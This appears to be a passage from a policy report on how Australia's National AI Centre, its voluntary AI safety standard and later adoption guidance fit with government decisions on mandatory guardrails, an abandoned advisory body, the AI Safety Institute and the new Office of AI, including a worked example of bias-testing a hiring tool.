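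Only the tenth guardrail was clearly different. The department proposed a conformity assessment, a formal check that a system meets the rules, while the centre asked for consultation. The centre said that better records and testing would help businesses prepare for such a check. It also told them that the standard "sets expectations for what future legislation may look like", but the publication carried a disclaimer that it did not commit the government to any course of action.

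The move may have helped the centre and the policy staff agree on the final wording, but it probably wasn't the main reason for the match. InnovationAus' *Australia proposes mandatory guardrails for AI* reports that twelve experts led the work on the mandatory guardrails over seven months, so that work also began while the centre was in CSIRO. One of the experts was Bill Simpson-Young, whose organisation was helping to write the voluntary standard, according to the Gradient Institute's *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard*.

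### Testing an AI hiring tool

The fourth guardrail, on testing, illustrates how much the centre was asking of businesses. A retailer might buy software that shortlists job applicants. The centre named tools that rank applicants as an example of AI with far greater potential for harm than, say, a program that reorders stock.

The retailer would start from its risk assessment. If one risk is that the tool unfairly rejects women, the retailer needs a measurable "acceptance criterion" for that risk. The centre let businesses choose their own thresholds, as long as they recorded their reasons. The retailer might require the tool to shortlist qualified women at no less than 90% of the rate for qualified men.

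Next, the retailer would test the tool on realistic applications that the supplier had not used to train it. Suppose it uses applications from 400 past applicants whom its recruiters judged qualified, half of them women. The tool shortlists 160 of the 200 men (80%) and 120 of the 200 women (60%). The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool fails.

The centre asked for a report on the causes of any failure and how to fix them. Perhaps the tool was marking people down for career breaks. The supplier corrects this, and on a fresh set of 400 applications the tool shortlists 78% of the men and 74% of the women. The women's rate is now about 95% of the men's, and the accountable person can approve the tool. The test still has a weakness, because the recruiters who judged the past applicants may have been biased.

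After that, the retailer would keep checking the results, give applicants a way to report problems, and decide whether the risk justified regular audits. Its contract with the supplier should specify which of them does the monitoring.

For a retailer, skipping all these steps would not in itself have been illegal, because the standard was voluntary. The retailer could still have broken anti-discrimination law if the tool treated women unfairly. The mandatory guardrails would have required testing before any harm occurred, assuming the government classed hiring as high-risk.

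### From safety standard to adoption guidance

The centre began work on a new version in late 2024 and published it as *Guidance for AI Adoption* on 21 October 2025. The new version condensed the ten guardrails into six practices and extended them to developers.

| Practice in the 2025 guidance | Main subjects carried over from the 2024 standard |
|---|---|
| Decide who is accountable | Accountability |
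| Understand impacts and plan accordingly | Consulting affected people; letting them challenge decisions |
| Measure and manage risks | Risk management |
| Share essential information | Telling people about AI; sharing information with suppliers and customers; records |
| Test and monitor | Testing; data and cybersecurity |
| Maintain human control | Human oversight |

The shorter of the two versions is for organisations new to AI and would give the retailer much less to do at the start. The retailer would ask the supplier for proof of proper testing, run its own test and then monitor the tool, and could consider independent testing later. The National AI Centre (2025) said that it had kept all the practices from the 2024 standard in the longer version, which is for specialists.

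The centre said it made the change because most of the industry representatives it heard from wanted simpler advice, especially for small businesses. It also cited a 2025 survey in which 78% of organisations agreed with statements about ethical AI, but only 29% had put the relevant practices in place.

The centre also changed how it presented the advice. The new title referred to adoption instead of safety, and the practices no longer used the word "guardrails". In 2024, the reasons the centre gave for following the standard included preparing for future legislation. In 2025, it listed trust, lower risk, confidence and help with a complicated set of rules and standards, but no longer mentioned preparing for a new AI law.

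This could mean the centre already knew the government was losing interest in mandatory guardrails, or it could just reflect a wish to simplify the document. When the centre began the rewrite, Ed Husic was still minister and working towards mandatory rules.

CSIRO remained involved through a Data61 team, which led the work on transparency and on explaining AI decisions, according to CSIRO's *Collaboration with the National AI Centre (NAIC)*. So the centre could still draw on CSIRO's researchers for safety guidance more than a year after leaving.

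### The National AI Plan drops the mandatory guardrails

The government released the National AI Plan on 2 December 2025, six weeks after the new guidance. It decided to rely on existing laws and regulators rather than go ahead with the mandatory guardrails or a separate AI Act. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called this "a major reversal". Kimberlee Weatherall had been one of the experts advising the department on the guardrails.

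In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the government argued that most existing laws apply whatever technology a business uses, and that regulators know their own sectors best. It said it would pass targeted laws where it found gaps. This argument is reasonable for the hiring tool, since discrimination is already illegal. But the proposed guardrails were meant to prevent harm, whereas an applicant usually has to suspect discrimination before complaining about it. In 2024, the department had also reported a broad consensus that voluntary commitments were not enough.

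Without the mandatory guardrails, the centre's guidance became more important, although businesses were no more obliged to follow it than before. In the plan, the government listed the guidance as its first example of how it was encouraging responsible AI. It also asked the centre to build an online platform for guidance, training and examples. In its March 2026 response to a Senate inquiry, the Australian Government (2026) said it was offering one million free places on a short online course based on the guidance.

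The centre also wrote a guide to labelling and watermarking AI-generated content, published in December 2025. The guide is better evidence of integration than the 2024 standard, because the government had first given the labelling work to the department's own officials.

### The abandoned advisory body

In the same Budget measure as the centre's move, the government promised a permanent AI advisory body, which was supposed to follow the temporary expert group. Dudley-Nicholson reported in *Budget reveals plans to generate AI rules, restrictions* that the body's first task would be to identify high-risk uses of AI and propose mandatory limits. Its members would have come from industry, universities and civil society, giving the government a standing source of outside advice alongside the centre.

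The department never set up the AI advisory board. In answers reported in December 2025, it told Senator Jane Hume that appointments "will not proceed", according to Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025). The department would instead use existing arrangements, targeted consultations and a new AI Safety Institute. A spokesperson for Tim Ayres, the minister, said "a more dynamic and responsible approach" had superseded the proposal.

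By then, the government no longer planned to introduce the mandatory guardrails, which removed much of the body's original purpose. The body could still have advised on whether existing laws were working, or whether the centre's guidance was strong enough. It is unclear what happened to its share of the $21.6 million the government had promised to the body and the centre.

### How the centre and the AI Safety Institute divide the work

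The AI Safety Institute is also part of the department. Ayres announced the institute in November 2025, during National AI Week, which the centre hosts. The government gave the institute $29.8 million over four years, more than it had promised the centre and the advisory body in 2024.

The centre mainly advises organisations that use AI, while the institute mainly advises the government. The institute tests frontier models, studies the risks that can come from how developers build them, and tracks the harm AI does in practice. It shares its findings with ministers and regulators. It is not a regulator and cannot fine companies or order them to withdraw products.

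If the retailer's hiring tool used a general-purpose model from a large AI company, the institute might test that model for dangerous or unreliable behaviour. The centre would tell the retailer how to check its shortlists for bias. A regulator or court would deal with any breach of the law.

The boundary is less clear for companies that develop AI, because the centre now writes guidance for them and the institute publishes research for industry. The government said in the plan that the two would collaborate but gave few details. It should be easier for them to avoid giving conflicting advice in the same department than if the centre had stayed in CSIRO.

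### The argument over independence

The centre's own independence seems to have drawn little public debate. Critics have focused on the advisory body and the institute, but some of their criticisms also apply to the centre.

One argument for putting such bodies in a department is that information moves faster. Officials can tell the centre about a policy change early, and the centre can tell them which parts businesses will struggle to follow. Ministers may also take more notice of people who work for them. Ayres said the institute would be "in the heart of government", working in the department (Ayres, in *Interview with Sabra Lane, ABC AM*).

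David Pocock, an independent senator, later questioned Ayres about the institute at Senate Estimates. He complained mainly that it had much less money than similar bodies in Britain and Canada. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* reports that Ayres replied, "I have no apprehensions about the capacity of this department" to give "frank and fearless advice". Ayres also pointed out that the British and Canadian institutes are inside government departments. He was defending the institute and did not mention the centre.

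However, frank advice to a minister is usually private. If the centre's staff thought voluntary guidance was too weak for hiring tools, they could tell Ayres, but the public would probably never know. Weatherall, as an academic, could openly criticise the government for dropping the guardrails, but Lee Hickin could hardly do so as the official who runs the centre.

Critics of the advisory body's cancellation had wanted the body to do different things. Alex Hawke, the opposition's industry spokesperson, called the decision "a kick in the teeth for the Australian business community" because the body was meant to connect business with government. The centre can already do some of that work. Pocock, who accused the government of repeating "industry lines", wanted ministers to listen more to independent researchers and civil society. The centre is a poor substitute for those outside voices because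 its staff are officials and its main job is to help organisations use AI.

Another objection is that a body inside a department has to follow every change in government policy. The centre did stop presenting its advice as preparation for a new law, but it would have had to do that in CSIRO too once the government had dropped the guardrails. It kept recommending the same practices, and there is no good evidence that it weakened its advice to please ministers.

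CSIRO's Board might have given the centre somewhat more freedom to disagree in public, but the centre was never set up to judge government policy. The outside experts on the advisory body would have been better placed to do that. Cancelling that body therefore probably reduced independent scrutiny more than moving the centre did.

### The Office of AI

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government had to move beyond an "issue-by-issue, sector-by-sector" approach when he announced the Office of AI in July 2026, according to ChannelNews' *Albanese Unveils ‘World-First’ AI Office With New Rules For Data Centres*. This was a change from the National AI Plan, in which the government had left most AI risks to each sector's regulators.

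The government expects to legislate the office's new AI standards in the first half of 2027. Unlike the centre's 2024 standard, these will be mandatory. Operators of large data centres would have to underwrite new power supplies, pay the full cost of their grid connections, put at least as much electricity into the grid as they use, and limit their water use. The government has also promised strong copyright protection for writers, musicians and other creators.

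The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the office additional bureaucracy, and Aaron Violi, the opposition's digital economy spokesperson, said it was "three years too late".

The change weakens one of the reasons for moving the centre. The government had put it in the industry department partly so that it would be close to the people making AI policy, but the Prime Minister's department will now coordinate some of the most important decisions. The effect may be small for now, because the industry department is still working on the standards with the new office, and few of the businesses that the centre advises run large data centres.

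The split between organisations would matter more if the government extended the standards to everyday uses of AI, such as hiring. One organisation would then coordinate the legal duties while another wrote the guidance, much as in early 2024. The centre would still be closer to the work on legal duties than it was in CSIRO, because both organisations would be departments that answer directly to ministers.

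The government's plans for an AI safety regulator, which ABC News reported in November 2026, make the centre's position harder to predict. If the regulator gets powers over how businesses use AI, it may write its own guidance for them. It is not yet clear how the regulator and the centre would share that work.
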